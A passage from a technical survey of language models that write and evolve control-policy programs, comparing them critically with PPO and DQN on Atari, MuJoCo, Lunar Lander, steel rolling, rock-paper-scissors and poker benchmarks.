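For that engineer the comparison is reasonable, and it may understate PromptPO's advantage. On each NoiseWorld board, Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill tried 81 settings for PPO with three random seeds each, or 243 training runs. Their training curves don't account for that search, and PromptPO has few settings to tune.

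The comparison is much weaker evidence about which method learns better. PromptPO, like Zhang and colleagues' coding agent, has access to the reward function, and Gemini's training data may also have covered the environment. In an early test, Gemini reproduced a published maze layout from memory, so Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill drew a new one. NoiseWorld rules out memorized boards but not general knowledge. Most of the solution is recognizing that value iteration suits a random grid, and a network starting from random weights has no such knowledge to draw on.

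Comparing methods by environment steps also favors PromptPO, because it leaves out the cost of running Gemini. Steps are the right unit when each one adds wear to a robot or puts a patient at risk. In a fast simulator, a few million extra steps may cost less than the model calls.

### Atari games

Atari games are a standard benchmark for neural policies. In *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization*, Kuang, Rong and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write programs to play three of them. A separate tool, OCAtari, converted each screen into a list of objects with positions, sizes and velocities, so the programs did not have to process pixels.

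A person divided each policy into functions, such as one that predicts the ball's path and one that chooses a move, and wrote a description and some starter code for each. Claude then had 20 rounds to rewrite the functions. In each round it received a recording of up to 400 steps and a message about the score in a full game. Each message came from a template and included advice for that level of performance, such as improving the paddle's position. In Pong, the best score was 7 with only the recordings and 21, the maximum, with the full-game messages as well.

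| Game | Code policy | DQN | PPO | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 (43 min) | 20 (10 h 6 min) | 19 (2 h 24 min) | 14.59 |
| Breakout | 353 (1 h 31 min) | 302 (26 h 54 min) | 443 (3 h 8 min) | 30.47 |
| Space Invaders | 1,200 (36 min) | 1,383 (26 h 52 min) | 939 (5 h 39 min) | 1,668.67 |

DQN, another standard algorithm, trains a network to estimate the value of each action. The code policies took 52% to 98% less time to train than the neural ones.

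The Pong program is easy to follow. The paddle is at $x = 140$, and the ball bounces off walls at $y = 30$ and $y = 190$. Suppose the ball is at $x = 80$, $y = 100$, moving 4 to the right and 8 down at each step. It will reach the paddle in $(140 - 80)/4 = 15$ steps. Without walls it would be at $y = 100 + 15 \times 8 = 220$, which is past the lower wall, so the program reflects it to $2 \times 190 - 220 = 160$ and sends the paddle there. The program doesn't check which way the ball is going, so when the ball is moving away, the time comes out negative and the program calculates where the ball came from instead. This evidently does no harm, since the program gets a perfect score.

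The results are less impressive than they look in the table, for two reasons. People supplied part of the strategy, since the description for Breakout includes advice to open tunnels through the bricks. The training times also depend on the setup. Kuang and colleagues note that a heavily optimized neural method, running 32 copies of the game at once, can learn to score about 450 at Breakout in 33 minutes.

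The neural policies in that table also had to learn from pixels. *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* (Nie, Daull et al., 2026), a follow-up from an overlapping team, gave the networks the same object lists as the programs and extended the test to eight games. The programs were much faster to produce but usually scored lower. On a scale where random play is 0% and human play is 100%, the median score was 44% for the code policies, 72% for DQN and 108% for PPO. Across games, the middle half of the code policies' scores ranged from 3% to 100%. The code policies reached their best scores in a median of 8 minutes, compared with 292 for DQN and 219 for PPO.

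Nie and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. *Code to Control* used the newer Claude Haiku 4.5, and its code policies beat PPO on Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby, while PPO won on Pong, Breakout and Freeway. PPO trained for 20 million steps, and most of the code policies needed fewer than 60,000. The game scores are for the best single episode in each run, so one lucky game can inflate them.

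### Right structure, wrong numbers

The loss on MuJoCo may be due more to the numbers in Gemini's programs than to the programs' form. In a very small proportional controller, for example, a single number can matter a lot.

A motor has to bring a slider to a target. The slider starts 8 cm away, and the program is

`command = -k * error`

where `error` is the distance from the target. Suppose each unit of command moves the slider 4 cm. After one step the error is $1 - 4k$ times what it was. With $k = 0.1$, it shrinks by 40% each step, from 8 to 4.8 to 2.88. With $k = 0.25$, the slider arrives in one step. With $k = 0.5$, it jumps back and forth between 8 and −8 forever. With $k = 1$, the error triples each time, from 8 to −24 to 72.

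Pushing back against the error is right in every case, but the best $k$ depends on the motor's strength, so someone who hasn't seen the motor run can't know what $k$ should be. If the motor were ten times weaker, the best $k$ would be 2.5 instead of 0.25.

When a language model writes `-1.0 * error`, the constant is a natural guess, but it works very badly. Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis*, argue that language models are generally weak at choosing such constants. The models produce numbers as pieces of text and are unreliable at multi-step arithmetic, while small errors in a controller's constants can make it unstable. A search that scores whole programs gives a low score to a good structure with bad constants, and so discards it.

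In *Synthesizing Interpretable Control Policies through Large Language Model Guided Search*, Bosio and Mueller (2024) used an open model with 15 billion parameters to write controllers. They kept a population of programs and repeatedly asked the model to write one that improved on two good ones. Each run took around 10,000 programs and ten hours on one graphics card.

The best result was a very short program for swinging a pendulum upright with a motor too weak to lift it directly. Far from the top, the program pushes at full strength in the direction the pendulum is moving, which builds up the swing. Within 0.5 radians of the top, it switches to balancing with `5*x - 0.9*speed`, where `x` is the angle with its sign reversed, so the first term pushes against the lean. The code is correct, but Bosio and Mueller's mathematical version of the rule omits the sign reversal and, taken literally,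 would push the pendulum over.

Their other task was using a cup to catch a ball attached to it by a string. They watched the resulting program and saw that the ball often hit the side of the cup. They added two lines that lower the cup slightly when the ball is well above it, and the number of failures in 10,000 episodes fell noticeably.

### Letting an optimizer choose the constants

Bosio and colleagues have the language model write the program's structure and a numerical optimizer set its constants. After the model writes a program, a text search finds every number and replaces the numbers with `params[0]`, `params[1]` and so on. Most programs have fewer than 20 of these parameters. The optimizer, a (1+1) evolution strategy, changes all the parameters by small random amounts, runs the program, and keeps the new values if the return is no worse. It does this 100 times, and the program's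 score is the best return it reached.

On the slider, the program becomes `command = -params[0] * error`, starting from 1.0. Let the return be minus the total error over the next three steps. The optimizer might go like this:

| Value tried | Return | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −312 | Starting point |
| 0.7 | −87 | Keep |
| 0.9 | −215 | Reject |
| 0.4 | −9.4 | Keep |
| 0.3 | −2.0 | Keep |

Four short trials turn a useless program into a good one without another call to the language model. The program database also ignores constants when it checks for duplicates, so it doesn't keep showing the model programs that differ only in their numbers.

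Bosio and colleagues tested the method with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. They gave the search the same amount of time with and without the optimizer. The maximum return is 1,000 on every task.

| Task | Without tuning | With tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum swing-up | 533 | 591 |
| Ball in cup | 575 | 755 |
| Cheetah (two-legged runner) | 159 | 252 |
| Quadruped | 62 | 181 |
| Unitree A1 robot, walking backward | 34 | 153 |

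Tuning helped most on the walking tasks, which have more joints to control, but scores on those tasks are still low. A full score requires a speed of 10 meters per second, and the best runner reached 2.5. Bosio and colleagues don't compare these scores with those of neural policies.

The tuned pendulum program has the same structure as the 2024 program. It switches to balancing at 0.48 radians, and its two constants are 9.437 and 2.746, compared with 5 and 0.9 in the 2024 program.

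Bosio and colleagues report that tuning cuts the number of search steps by more than a factor of ten, but they count only rounds of program writing as search steps, not tuning trials. On the walking tasks, each program gets 100 tuning trials. If each trial uses the same ten episodes as scoring, at 1,000 steps per episode, tuning one program takes a million environment steps. This adds little time in simulation, because the tuning runs on the processor while the language model writes the next batch of programs on the graphics cards, but it would be impractical on a physical robot.

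Tuning can also make a program work when its code makes no sense. In the ball-in-cup task, according to Bosio and Mueller's description, the observation starts with the cup's horizontal position and height, followed by the ball's. The tuned program calls the first three numbers `ball_pos` and the rest `cup_pos`. As a result, a line that seems to compare the horizontal positions of the ball and the cup actually subtracts the cup's horizontal position from the ball's height. The program also tests whether an absolute value is greater than −12.071, which is always true. The optimizer still found constants that gave the program a score of 755, but a reader who trusted the variable names would misunderstand why it works.

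### Other ways to set the numbers

A policy's numbers can be fitted to examples of good behavior. In *Sample-Efficient Behavior Cloning Using General Domain Knowledge*, Zhu, Oh and Simmons (2025) gave GPT-4o a written description of an expert's strategy for the lunar-landing task. The model turned it into a policy with 15 adjustable parameters and guessed only the sign of each connection. Ordinary training then fitted most of the parameters to recorded landings. The policy learned to land from as few as five recordings. With the same recordings, its success rate was at least 20 percentage points higher than a similarly sized neural network's and at least 7 points higher than that of a network 25 times larger.

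A language model can also do better than guess if it sees how its earlier numbers performed. In R2PO, an open model with 20 billion parameters chooses all the constants itself, and it reached the maximum score of 500 in all ten cart-pole runs. This works only for policies small enough to write out in a prompt. Abu Hara and colleagues also report large wins over reinforcement learning, but the comparison was uneven because they gave every method the same number of episodes, not the same number of steps. Their inverted pendulum task gives one point per step and ends when the pole falls, so better policies get more experience per episode. The best neural baseline averaged 24 points, or about 100,000 steps over its 4,000 episodes. R2PO averaged 756, which would be about 3 million steps over the same number of episodes.

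### Building blocks for a walking robot

For continuous control, *Code to Control* goes further and has the language model set almost no numbers. Claude Opus 4.8 receives 40 recorded steps of random movement and lists 14 quantities that might be useful, called features. For HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, they include the body's tilt, its forward speed, the difference between the front and back legs, and two repeating signals that act as a clock. The prompt encourages the model to include features even if their usefulness is uncertain.

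The controller multiplies the features by a table of weights:

$$\text{action} = \mathrm{clip}\big(W\,\hat{\phi}(o,t),\ a_{\min},\ a_{\max}\big)$$

Here $\hat{\phi}(o,t)$ is the list of features for observation $o$ at time $t$, rescaled to comparable sizes, and clipping keeps the torques within the allowed range. HalfCheetah has six motors, so $W$ has 6 × 14 = 84 weights. Augmented Random Search sets them. It shifts all the weights in a random direction and then in the opposite one, runs an episode with each shift, and moves the weights toward the better result. The system repeats this for six separately written feature lists and keeps the best controller. The model never revises a list after seeing its score.

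*Code to Control* beat two methods that write a model of the environment in code and plan with it on nine of ten MuJoCo tasks. It didn't test PPO on these tasks or match the number of environment steps, so the result doesn't show that the controllers rival the best neural policies. The distances the robots covered are also revealing:

| Task | Return | Distance covered | Reward for staying upright |
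|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,959 | 212.6 m | No |
| Swimmer | 321 | 12.8 m | No |
| Walker2d | 1,389 | 3.1 m | Yes |
| Hopper | 1,155 | 1.5 m | Yes |
| Humanoid | 473 | −0.4 m | Yes |

HalfCheetah really runs. Hopper and Walker2d collect most of their return by standing more or less still, and Humanoid drifts slightly backward.

The HalfCheetah result suggests that PromptPO struggled with joint torques at least partly because its weights were poorly tuned. Ten candidates per round is very few for setting 84 weights. PromptPO also wrote only proportional controllers for these tasks, which may also have limited its performance.

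The same separation makes it possible to adapt a policy when the physics changes. *Code to Control* tested this on Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flaps through gaps between pipes. Unchanged, its three best programs survived to the 20,000-step limit under stronger gravity, added drag, a mid-game increase in gravity and narrower gaps. In five other cases a program failed, and refitting only its constants restored full survival in three of them. Refitting wasn't enough for reversed gravity, which needs different code.

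## Evolving a population of policy programs

A search that revises one program at a time can keep refining one idea without trying another. Evolutionary search keeps a population of programs, so it can improve the best ones while still developing others that are quite different.

New programs come from mutation, which changes one program, and crossover, which combines parts of two. Genetic programming, the traditional method, does both at random. Suppose one lunar-lander program brakes well but drifts off the pad, while another stays over the pad but lands hard. Random crossover cuts a piece out of one and pastes it into the other, perhaps putting a tilt angle where the program needs a speed. Most of the results are useless. A language model can read both programs and write one that combines the good braking with the good steering. It doesn't always succeed, but far more of its attempts make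 sense than those of random crossover. Each attempt also takes far longer, since a call to even a small model can take 20 seconds.

### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain et al., 2023) introduced FunSearch. Its prompt contains two earlier programs, labeled v0 and v1 in order of score, and the header of a new version for the model to write. A fixed skeleton handles the routine work, so the model writes only the key function. After about a million samples, FunSearch found a program that builds a set of 512 points in eight dimensions with no three in a line, larger than any previously known. *Evolution of Heuristics* (Liu, Tong et al., 2024) introduced EoH, which has the model state the idea behind each program before writing it and uses five different prompts to produce variants. On one task, EoH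 kept a population of 20 programs for 20 generations, using about 2,000 model calls. AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines, while FunSearch was limited to 10 or 20 lines. It needs thousands of samples instead of millions, and it can drop weak programs after a few easy tests. The user supplies a starting program and a script that scores candidates. Google made AlphaEvolve generally available in July 2026 (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*).

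FunSearch, EoH and AlphaEvolve were built for mathematics and optimization. The same methods can evolve a policy if the scoring script runs each program in a simulator.

### MLES and its four prompts

*Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* presents MLES, a system that adapts EoH to control tasks. MLES mainly adds pictures of what each program did, which it gives to a multimodal model (one that accepts images as well as text).

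For each program, MLES stores the Python code, a one-sentence rationale written by the model, the program's scores, and an image of its behavior. For Lunar Lander, the image overlays semi-transparent frames from one landing, so the whole descent is visible at once. In Car Racing, the camera follows the car, so overlaid frames would be unreadable. MLES instead draws the car's path on a map of the track and marks the visible area at regular time intervals. Closely spaced marks mean the car was moving slowly.

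The search cycles through four prompts, called operators. Two of them explore:

- E1 shows the model two parent programs with their rationales and asks for a program that works in a completely different way.
- E2 asks the model to identify the idea that the parents share and build a new program on it, which makes it the closest equivalent of crossover.

The other two modify a single parent, and they include its image:

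- M1_M asks the model to describe the behavior in the image, explain what went wrong and revise the logic.
- M2_M asks it to identify the important constants and change them.

MLES runs each new program, makes its image and adds it to the pool, then keeps the best 16. To choose parents, it ranks the pool by score and picks the program at rank $r$ with probability

$$p_r \propto e^{-c\,r}$$

where $c$ controls how strongly the choice favors the top. Take $c = 0.5$ as an illustration. The best policy is then $e^{0.5 \times 4} = e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely to become a parent as the fifth, and it accounts for 39% of all picks. EoH's original rule, $p_r \propto 1/(r+N)$ for a pool of $N$ programs, is much gentler. In a pool of 16, it makes the best program only 1.2 times as likely a parent as the fifth and gives it 9% of the picks. MLES favors the top more heavily because every new program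 costs a model call, so children of weak parents are an expensive gamble.

### How MLES compares with PPO

Each run of MLES used 2,000 queries to GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model. It tested every program on five landings in Lunar Lander or four tracks in Car Racing, for a total of 10,000 or 8,000 environment resets. PPO, DQN and EoH got the same number of resets. Each method had five runs, followed by tests on ten new landings or tracks.

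The Car Racing score is the percentage of the track completed. The Lunar Lander score is

$$0.6\,\frac{R}{200} + 0.2\left(1-\min\left(\frac{C}{100},\,1\right)\right) + 0.2\,S$$

where $R$ is the average return, $C$ the average fuel use and $S$ the share of successful landings. A policy that always lands, with a return of 240 and fuel use of 40, scores 0.72 + 0.12 + 0.20 = 1.04. A score above 1 means that every landing was safe.

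| Method | Lunar Lander, training | Lunar Lander, test | Car Racing, training | Car Racing, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 0.629 | 0.653 | 17.8 | 17.6 |
| DQN | 1.017 | 0.508 | 79.8 | 71.7 |
| PPO | 1.032 | 0.846 | 99.2 | 94.5 |
| EoH | 1.053 | 0.776 | 89.8 | 79.3 |
| MLES | 1.090 | 0.819 | 98.1 | 96.4 |

On the test tasks, PPO was slightly ahead on Lunar Lander and MLES slightly ahead on Car Racing. With five runs each, these gaps are too small to show that either method is better. MLES also had the advantage of starting with a working program supplied by people, while PPO started with random weights. Its other advantage was that it selected programs by the scores in the table, while PPO trained on the games' standard rewards.

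The drop from training to test is more worrying. On Lunar Lander, MLES's score fell from 1.090 to 0.819, so programs that landed safely every time in training failed some of the new landings. PPO's score also fell, from 1.032 to 0.846. The starting program's score didn't drop, presumably because nobody had tuned it to the five training landings.

One remedy is to let all 16 programs in the final pool vote on each action. This raised the Lunar Lander test score from 0.819 to 0.901, and averaging the programs' outputs raised the Car Racing score from 96.4 to 97.9. However, combining the programs makes the policy much harder to simulate by hand, since a reader has to work through all 16 to predict one action.

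The best Lunar Lander program has almost the same structure as the starting program, but the search changed most of the constants and added a term for the square of the vertical speed. When the lander is upright, directly above the pad and falling straight down at a height of 0.5 in the game's units, the starting program fires the main engine once the speed exceeds 0.6, while the evolved program waits until about 0.71. At a height of 1, the evolved program fires slightly earlier, at a speed of 1.04 instead of 1.1. The new term makes physical sense because the distance needed to stop grows with the square of the speed, and braking later near the ground can save fuel.

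### What the images and the starting program contributed

Removing parts of MLES, with three runs for each version, had very different effects on the two tasks:

| Version | Lunar Lander, training | Car Racing, training |
|---|---|---|
| Full MLES | 1.090 | 98.7 |
| No exploration prompts | 1.081 | 85.2 |
| No modification prompts | 0.629 | 83.2 |
| No written rationale | 1.038 | 88.8 |

Without the modification prompts, the exploration prompts never improved on the starting program's Lunar Lander score of 0.629. The exploration prompts did matter on Car Racing, where the starting program was poor and its approach needed replacing.

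This test removes revision altogether, so it doesn't isolate the value of the images. EoH is a better comparison because it also revises programs but doesn't use images. It trailed MLES by 4 points in 100 on Lunar Lander and by 17 on Car Racing. In a separate Lunar Lander experiment, two generations of revision improved the best program by 1.2% with no record of its behavior, 3.6% with a text record of its path and 4.4% with an image. Most of the added improvement came from giving the model a record, whether text or image.

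*REFLEX* (Wang, 2026) uses one call, the critic, to diagnose the program's failure from an image, and a separate call to write code from that diagnosis without seeing the image. With the same open Qwen model and ten runs each, REFLEX solved Lunar Lander in a median of 24 calls, against 49 for MLES and 43 for REFLEX without the critic. By 100 calls, all three had similar scores, so the critic reduced the number of calls needed but didn't lead to a better final program. MLES had found that splitting the work made revision slightly less effective. The results may differ because MLES's first call described the image, whereas REFLEX's critic has to name the failure and its cause.

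The choice of model mattered most when MLES had no starting program. On Lunar Lander, GPT-5-mini reached 1.013 from scratch, while GPT-4o-mini reached only 0.667, barely above the score of the starting program itself. On Car Racing, GPT-5-mini scored 100 with or without a starting program, and from scratch it needed 209 queries to overtake GPT-4o-mini's final score of 92. But with a starting program on Lunar Lander, GPT-5-mini finished slightly lower than GPT-4o-mini, at 1.065 against 1.090. A stronger model can evidently replace much of the knowledge that people put into the starting program, but it won't necessarily be better at refining a program it is given.

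The 2,000 queries MLES made for Car Racing cost about $0.42. A run also finished faster than PPO, in 6.5 hours rather than 33, partly because MLES ran eight programs at a time.

### More successful landings, but a lower return

In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) also used GPT-4o to evolve Lunar Lander programs. They first gave three methods about 45 model calls each. FunSearch's prompts led to an average return of 9, EoH's to 6, and EvoEngineer's to 67. EvoEngineer gives the model statistics from each episode, an analysis of failures and hints about the task. Results varied widely between runs, and FunSearch was designed to use about a million calls. Still, the ranking fits the evidence from MLES that models revise programs better when given information about how the programs failed.

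With 200 calls, or about a million environment steps, EvoEngineer produced a 59-line program that uses different rules at high, middle and low altitude. Its average return was 144, compared with 214 for PPO after the same number of steps, but it succeeded in 70% of episodes, compared with 60% for PPO. Guo and colleagues describe this as better reliability on safety-critical measures.

The success rate is the only such measure they report, and it is a poor measure of safety. An episode counts as a success if its return is at least 200, so a gentle landing that wastes fuel can count as a failure, just like a crash. The average returns suggest that the program's failures were much worse than PPO's. If 70% of the program's episodes earned at least 200, the other 30% averaged at most $(143.6 - 0.7 \times 200)/0.3 = 12$. For PPO, even if the successful episodes averaged a very high 300, the failures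 must have averaged $(214 - 0.6 \times 300)/0.4 = 85$. Guo and colleagues also write that evolved programs tend to succeed decisively or fail completely. For a real spacecraft, PPO's milder failures might well be preferable.

The difference in success rates may also be noise. The search scored each program on ten episodes, and if the final comparison also used ten, the gap between 70% and 60% is one landing.

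### Dividing the search budget

Anyone who evolves a pool of programs has to decide how long to search, which program to use and whether it is safe. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi et al., 2026) studies these decisions in a simulation of hot steel rolling. A mill squeezes a heated slab in up to 25 passes. Before each pass, the policy chooses how much thickness to remove, how long to wait and how fast to roll. The aim is to reach the right thickness, temperature and grain size without overloading the mill.

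In each iteration, Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed three strategies, picked one and wrote a program, then received a breakdown of the program's scores on eight jobs. In each run, it mostly refined the best program so far, but was told to try something radically different whenever progress stalled. The best program from 52 runs and 730 iterations scored 55.5 on average, compared with 41.0 for a simple hand-written one. It controlled temperature much better, but it exceeded the mill's force or torque limits 13 times in 81 test jobs, compared with 4 for the hand-written program. Siboni and colleagues didn't compare it with a neural policy.

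Half the runs had found their best program by iteration 4, which raises the question of when to start again. Suppose a 10-iteration run has a 20% chance of reaching some target score. Two such runs have a $1 - 0.8^2 = 36\%$ chance, so a single 20-iteration run is worth the same budget only if its chance is at least 36%. More generally, if $F_l(x)$ is the probability that a run of length $l$ finds nothing better than $x$, then for several independent runs

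$$P(\text{best} \le x) = \prod_i F_{l_i}(x)$$

Siboni and colleagues estimated these probabilities from the 52 runs and found that 10 to 20 iterations per run worked best. With a total of 20 iterations, two runs of 10 and one run of 20 were practically tied, at 40.8 and 40.6. With a total of 40, the best split reached 45.4, while 40 one-iteration runs reached 36.4. Runs of 30 iterations did slightly worse than the best split.

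The best run length for a new task isn't known in advance, so a schedule by the computer scientist Michael Luby and colleagues mixes lengths: 5, 5, 10, 5, 5, 10, 20, and so on. In the 15 runs of the steel experiment, the lengths 5, 10, 20 and 40 each got 40 iterations in total, so no single bad length could waste most of the budget. The schedule reached a score of 51.6 in 160 iterations. In simulations based on the earlier runs, it needed 1.1 to 1.8 times as many iterations as the best fixed length, depending on the target score. These results come from one task and one model, and the best length could easily be different for others.

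Some of the budget went to repeated work. When a conversation got too long, the system summarized the older messages, and the model later rediscovered useful edits that the summary had left out. Other systems are designed to save specific information from earlier attempts. REFLEX stores useful snippets of code and tracks how much they improve the programs that use them. In *MEMENTO*, Sygkounas, Aregbede and colleagues (2026) give the model a list of rejected edits so that it doesn't keep trying them as it improves the current best program. They evolved a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with a simulated robot arm, then ran it on a physical one.

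### Choosing a program for each job

The program with the highest average score can still handle some jobs badly. A rolling job is known in advance and takes well under a second to simulate, so Siboni and colleagues suggest simulating each new job with several programs and using whichever does best.

The programs in the population should have different strengths. Suppose program A scores 60 and 20 on two jobs, B scores 58 and 22, and C scores 10 and 50. A and B have the best averages, but if we take the better score on each job, the two together reach only 60 and 22, while A and C reach 60 and 50. The selection method therefore starts with the best program and keeps adding whichever one most improves the combined result.

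On the 81 test jobs, the best single program averaged 60.9. Choosing from all 18 programs in its run raised this to 65.1, and four programs were enough for 90% of the gain. The advantage held when the four were selected on half of the jobs and tested on the other half.

The gain was larger on 42 jobs outside the range used in the search, such as those with thicker slabs or thinner targets. The best single program averaged 41.8 and failed to finish five jobs, while the hand-written program failed to finish two. The group of four averaged 58.7 and failed to finish one. This method depends on an accurate simulator and a job known in advance. A walking robot can't test four programs on the next patch of ice and then choose the best one, but it could let them vote, as MLES did.

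### Checking programs before use

Siboni and colleagues also built an automatic audit, which takes a median of 0.05 seconds per program. It scans the code for forbidden operations and possible division by zero, works out the range of possible outputs, and checks 11 rules about how a rolling policy should behave. Where it can, it uses Z3, an automated theorem prover, to prove that a rule holds for all valid inputs. It tests the remaining rules on 207 inputs.

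Z3 proved that all 174 programs obey three safety rules: they never roll the slab thinner than the target, never exceed the mill's limit for one pass, and never request a negative reduction. These proofs reveal little about the individual programs, because they work by showing that every reduction on the simulator's list of allowed reductions obeys the rules. The simulator enforces this list for every program.

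The best program passed all three and could still get stuck. In one of the five jobs it failed to finish, it had to roll a 100 mm slab down to 2 mm. It reached 5.400015 mm, which left 3.400015 mm to remove when the largest allowed reduction was 3.4 mm. The program makes its final pass only if the remaining amount fits within the limit, so it requested a 0.5 mm reduction instead. The simulator ignores reductions below 1 mm, so nothing changed, and the program repeated the request until the episode ended. None of the 11 rules required progress. They would have caught the problem if one had required the program to request at least 1 mm whenever that much remained and the mill allowed it.

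The audit also had bugs. One rule requires a larger reduction for a thicker slab when everything else is equal. An early version of the audit wrongly reported that it had proved this for 63 programs, including the best one. The best program actually breaks the rule. With a 5 mm target, it requests a reduction of 2.0 mm for a 7.00 mm slab but only 0.7 mm for a 7.05 mm slab. The code that translated programs for Z3 had failed to follow part of the calculation and kept an old value, so Z3's proof was correct but applied to a different program. After the fix, the audit could not prove the rule for any of the 174 programs, so it tested the rule on 207 inputs instead. Thirteen programs failed, but the best program passed because none of those inputs exposed its error.

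## Programs that play against other programs

Unlike a steel mill, an opponent in a game can adapt to the program it faces. A program may beat every opponent it meets during the search and then lose to one that plays differently, so a high average return means little unless we know which opponents the program played.

### Best responses and equilibrium

Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and an opponent throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against this opponent, paper scores 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per throw on average, rock scores 0, and scissors scores −0.25. Paper is therefore the best response, meaning the strategy that scores the most against this opponent. The opponent's exploitability is the best response's average score against it, which here is 0.25 per throw, or 250 over 1,000 throws.

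A player who throws rock, paper and scissors at random with equal probability has an exploitability of zero. If both players do this, neither can gain by changing strategy, so their strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Equilibrium play is safe, but it only breaks even on average, even against an opponent who always throws rock.

Training each new policy only against the latest one can cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which avoids this by keeping every policy it finds. In each round, PSRO plays the policies against one another, calculates their equilibrium mixture, and adds a best response to that mixture. If it starts with rock, it adds paper. Paper beats rock, so the new mixture is all paper, and PSRO adds scissors. The equilibrium is then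 a third of each, and no policy can beat it.

Bigger games have too many strategies to check one by one, so the original PSRO trains a neural network as each best response. This produces a pool of policies that people can't read.

### Writing the counter-program

In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes and colleagues at Google DeepMind had Gemini 2.5 Pro write each best response as a Python program. The prompt contains the rules and either the source code of opponents in the pool or a plain-English summary of how they play. The search lasts 20 rounds. There are three ways to produce each program. Gemini can write it from a single prompt. In linear refinement, Gemini rewrites a losing program up to ten times after seeing the result. The third option is AlphaEvolve, which here scores each program by its average return against the current mixture of opponents.

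Hennes and colleagues tested the final mixtures in matches of 1,000 throws against 43 hand-written bots from international rock-paper-scissors competitions. The bots range from one that always throws rock to competition winners that combine many predictors. The worst loss in the table is a method's average loss to the bot that did best against it, and the aggregate score is the average return minus the worst loss.

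| Method | Average return | Worst loss | Aggregate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear refinement, shown source code | 159.8 | 37.7 | 122.1 |
| Single prompt, shown summaries | 130.2 | 66.7 | 63.5 |
| AlphaEvolve, shown summaries | 50.5 | 25.2 | 25.4 |
| Single prompt, shown no opponents | 135.3 | 614.2 | −478.9 |
| PSRO with neural networks | −108.9 | 423.2 | −532.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B choosing each throw | 193.2 | 67.2 | 126.0 |
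| Regret minimizer | 164.8 | 16.3 | 148.5 |

The large lead over neural PSRO is weak evidence for the new method, because the networks did much worse than throwing at random, which would average about 0. The regret minimizer, which learns from how much better its other choices would have done, is a stronger baseline. It also trained without the 43 bots, and it beat every version of the new method. The score of 122.1 slightly overstates the new method's performance, because it is the best of 14 versions that Hennes and colleagues scored on the same bots.

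Linear refinement roughly matched Gemma, a language model with 27 billion parameters, with far fewer model calls. Gemma needs 1,000 calls per match. Linear refinement needs at most 220 calls to write the whole pool, and none after that.

AlphaEvolve's low score partly reflects what PSRO optimizes. Weak players soon drop out of the equilibrium mixture, so PSRO stops rewarding programs that exploit them. AlphaEvolve's worst loss was still the smallest of the Gemini-based methods. Linear refinement's score depended heavily on which opponents' code was in Gemini's prompt. It was 122.1 with the top five opponents, but −125.8 with only those that had enough weight in the mixture. Hennes and colleagues suggest that the mixture often puts nearly all its weight on one recent program, so Gemini writes a narrow counter to it.

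Gemini's training data presumably included material on rock-paper-scissors strategy, as Hennes and colleagues acknowledge. Its average return was about the same whether or not a single prompt described the opponents, so prior knowledge probably accounts for most of that return. The descriptions mainly reduced the worst loss, from 614.2 to 66.7.

The best single program averaged 238.3, enough to place between second and third in the competition. It runs 32 predictors at once. Some look for patterns in the opponent's throws, and others assume that the opponent is predicting the program. After each throw, every predictor's score shrinks by 1.5%, and those that guessed correctly gain a point. A predictor that is always right settles at about 67, and one that is right a third of the time at about 22. The program weights each predictor's vote by the fifth power of its score, so the first predictor's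 vote counts $3^5 = 243$ times as much as the second's and can outweigh 31 such votes combined. The code is easy to follow, but nobody could work out a throw by hand in the middle of a match, because it depends on counts from hundreds of earlier throws.

### Poker, and a weak test of exploitability

Hennes and colleagues also used Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with six cards, one private card per player, one shared card and two rounds of betting. Each match lasts 100 hands. The three test opponents were a player that always calls, one that folds whenever it can, and a near-equilibrium player calculated by CFR+, a standard solver.

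| Method | Average return | Worst loss | Aggregate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | 49.3 | 4.4 | 44.9 |
| Linear refinement | 43.8 | 9.8 | 34.0 |
| Single prompt | 40.4 | 19.6 | 20.7 |
| PSRO with neural networks | 13.3 | 58.4 | −45.0 |
| CFR+ | 39.8 | 0.0 | 39.8 |

AlphaEvolve came out ahead of the equilibrium player by exploiting the opponent that always calls, winning 110.3 from it against CFR+'s 62.1. The best program estimates how often its opponent folds and calculates what a raise is worth. Suppose the pot holds 6 chips, a raise costs 4, the opponent folds with probability $f$, and the program wins with probability $q$ if the opponent calls. The raise is worth

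$$6f + (1-f)\big[10q - 4(1-q)\big]$$

Against an opponent who always folds, raising wins 6 chips whatever cards the program holds, so it should always bluff. Against an opponent who never folds, raising wins $14q - 4$ chips on average, where $q$ is the program's chance of winning the showdown. Checking and going to a showdown wins $6q$ on average, so the program should raise only if $q$ is greater than one half.

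The worst loss of 4.4 is not good evidence that AlphaEvolve's programs are hard to exploit. All the worst losses came against CFR+, and an equilibrium player doesn't adapt to exploit its opponent's weaknesses. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a bot that always throws rock breaks even on average against the equilibrium strategy of throwing at random, but it loses every throw to a bot that always throws paper. A proper test would search for a best response to the finished programs.

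The poker program's own description is also wrong. It describes a strategy built on a single "bravery" parameter that adapts to the opponent, but the constructor never creates this parameter, and the method that is supposed to adjust it only records which player is which. In a shorter version of the paper, Hennes and colleagues list "bravery" parameters among their findings from the generated code. Another program may have one, but a reader of this program would do better to rely on the calculation than the description.

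### A pool ranked by wins

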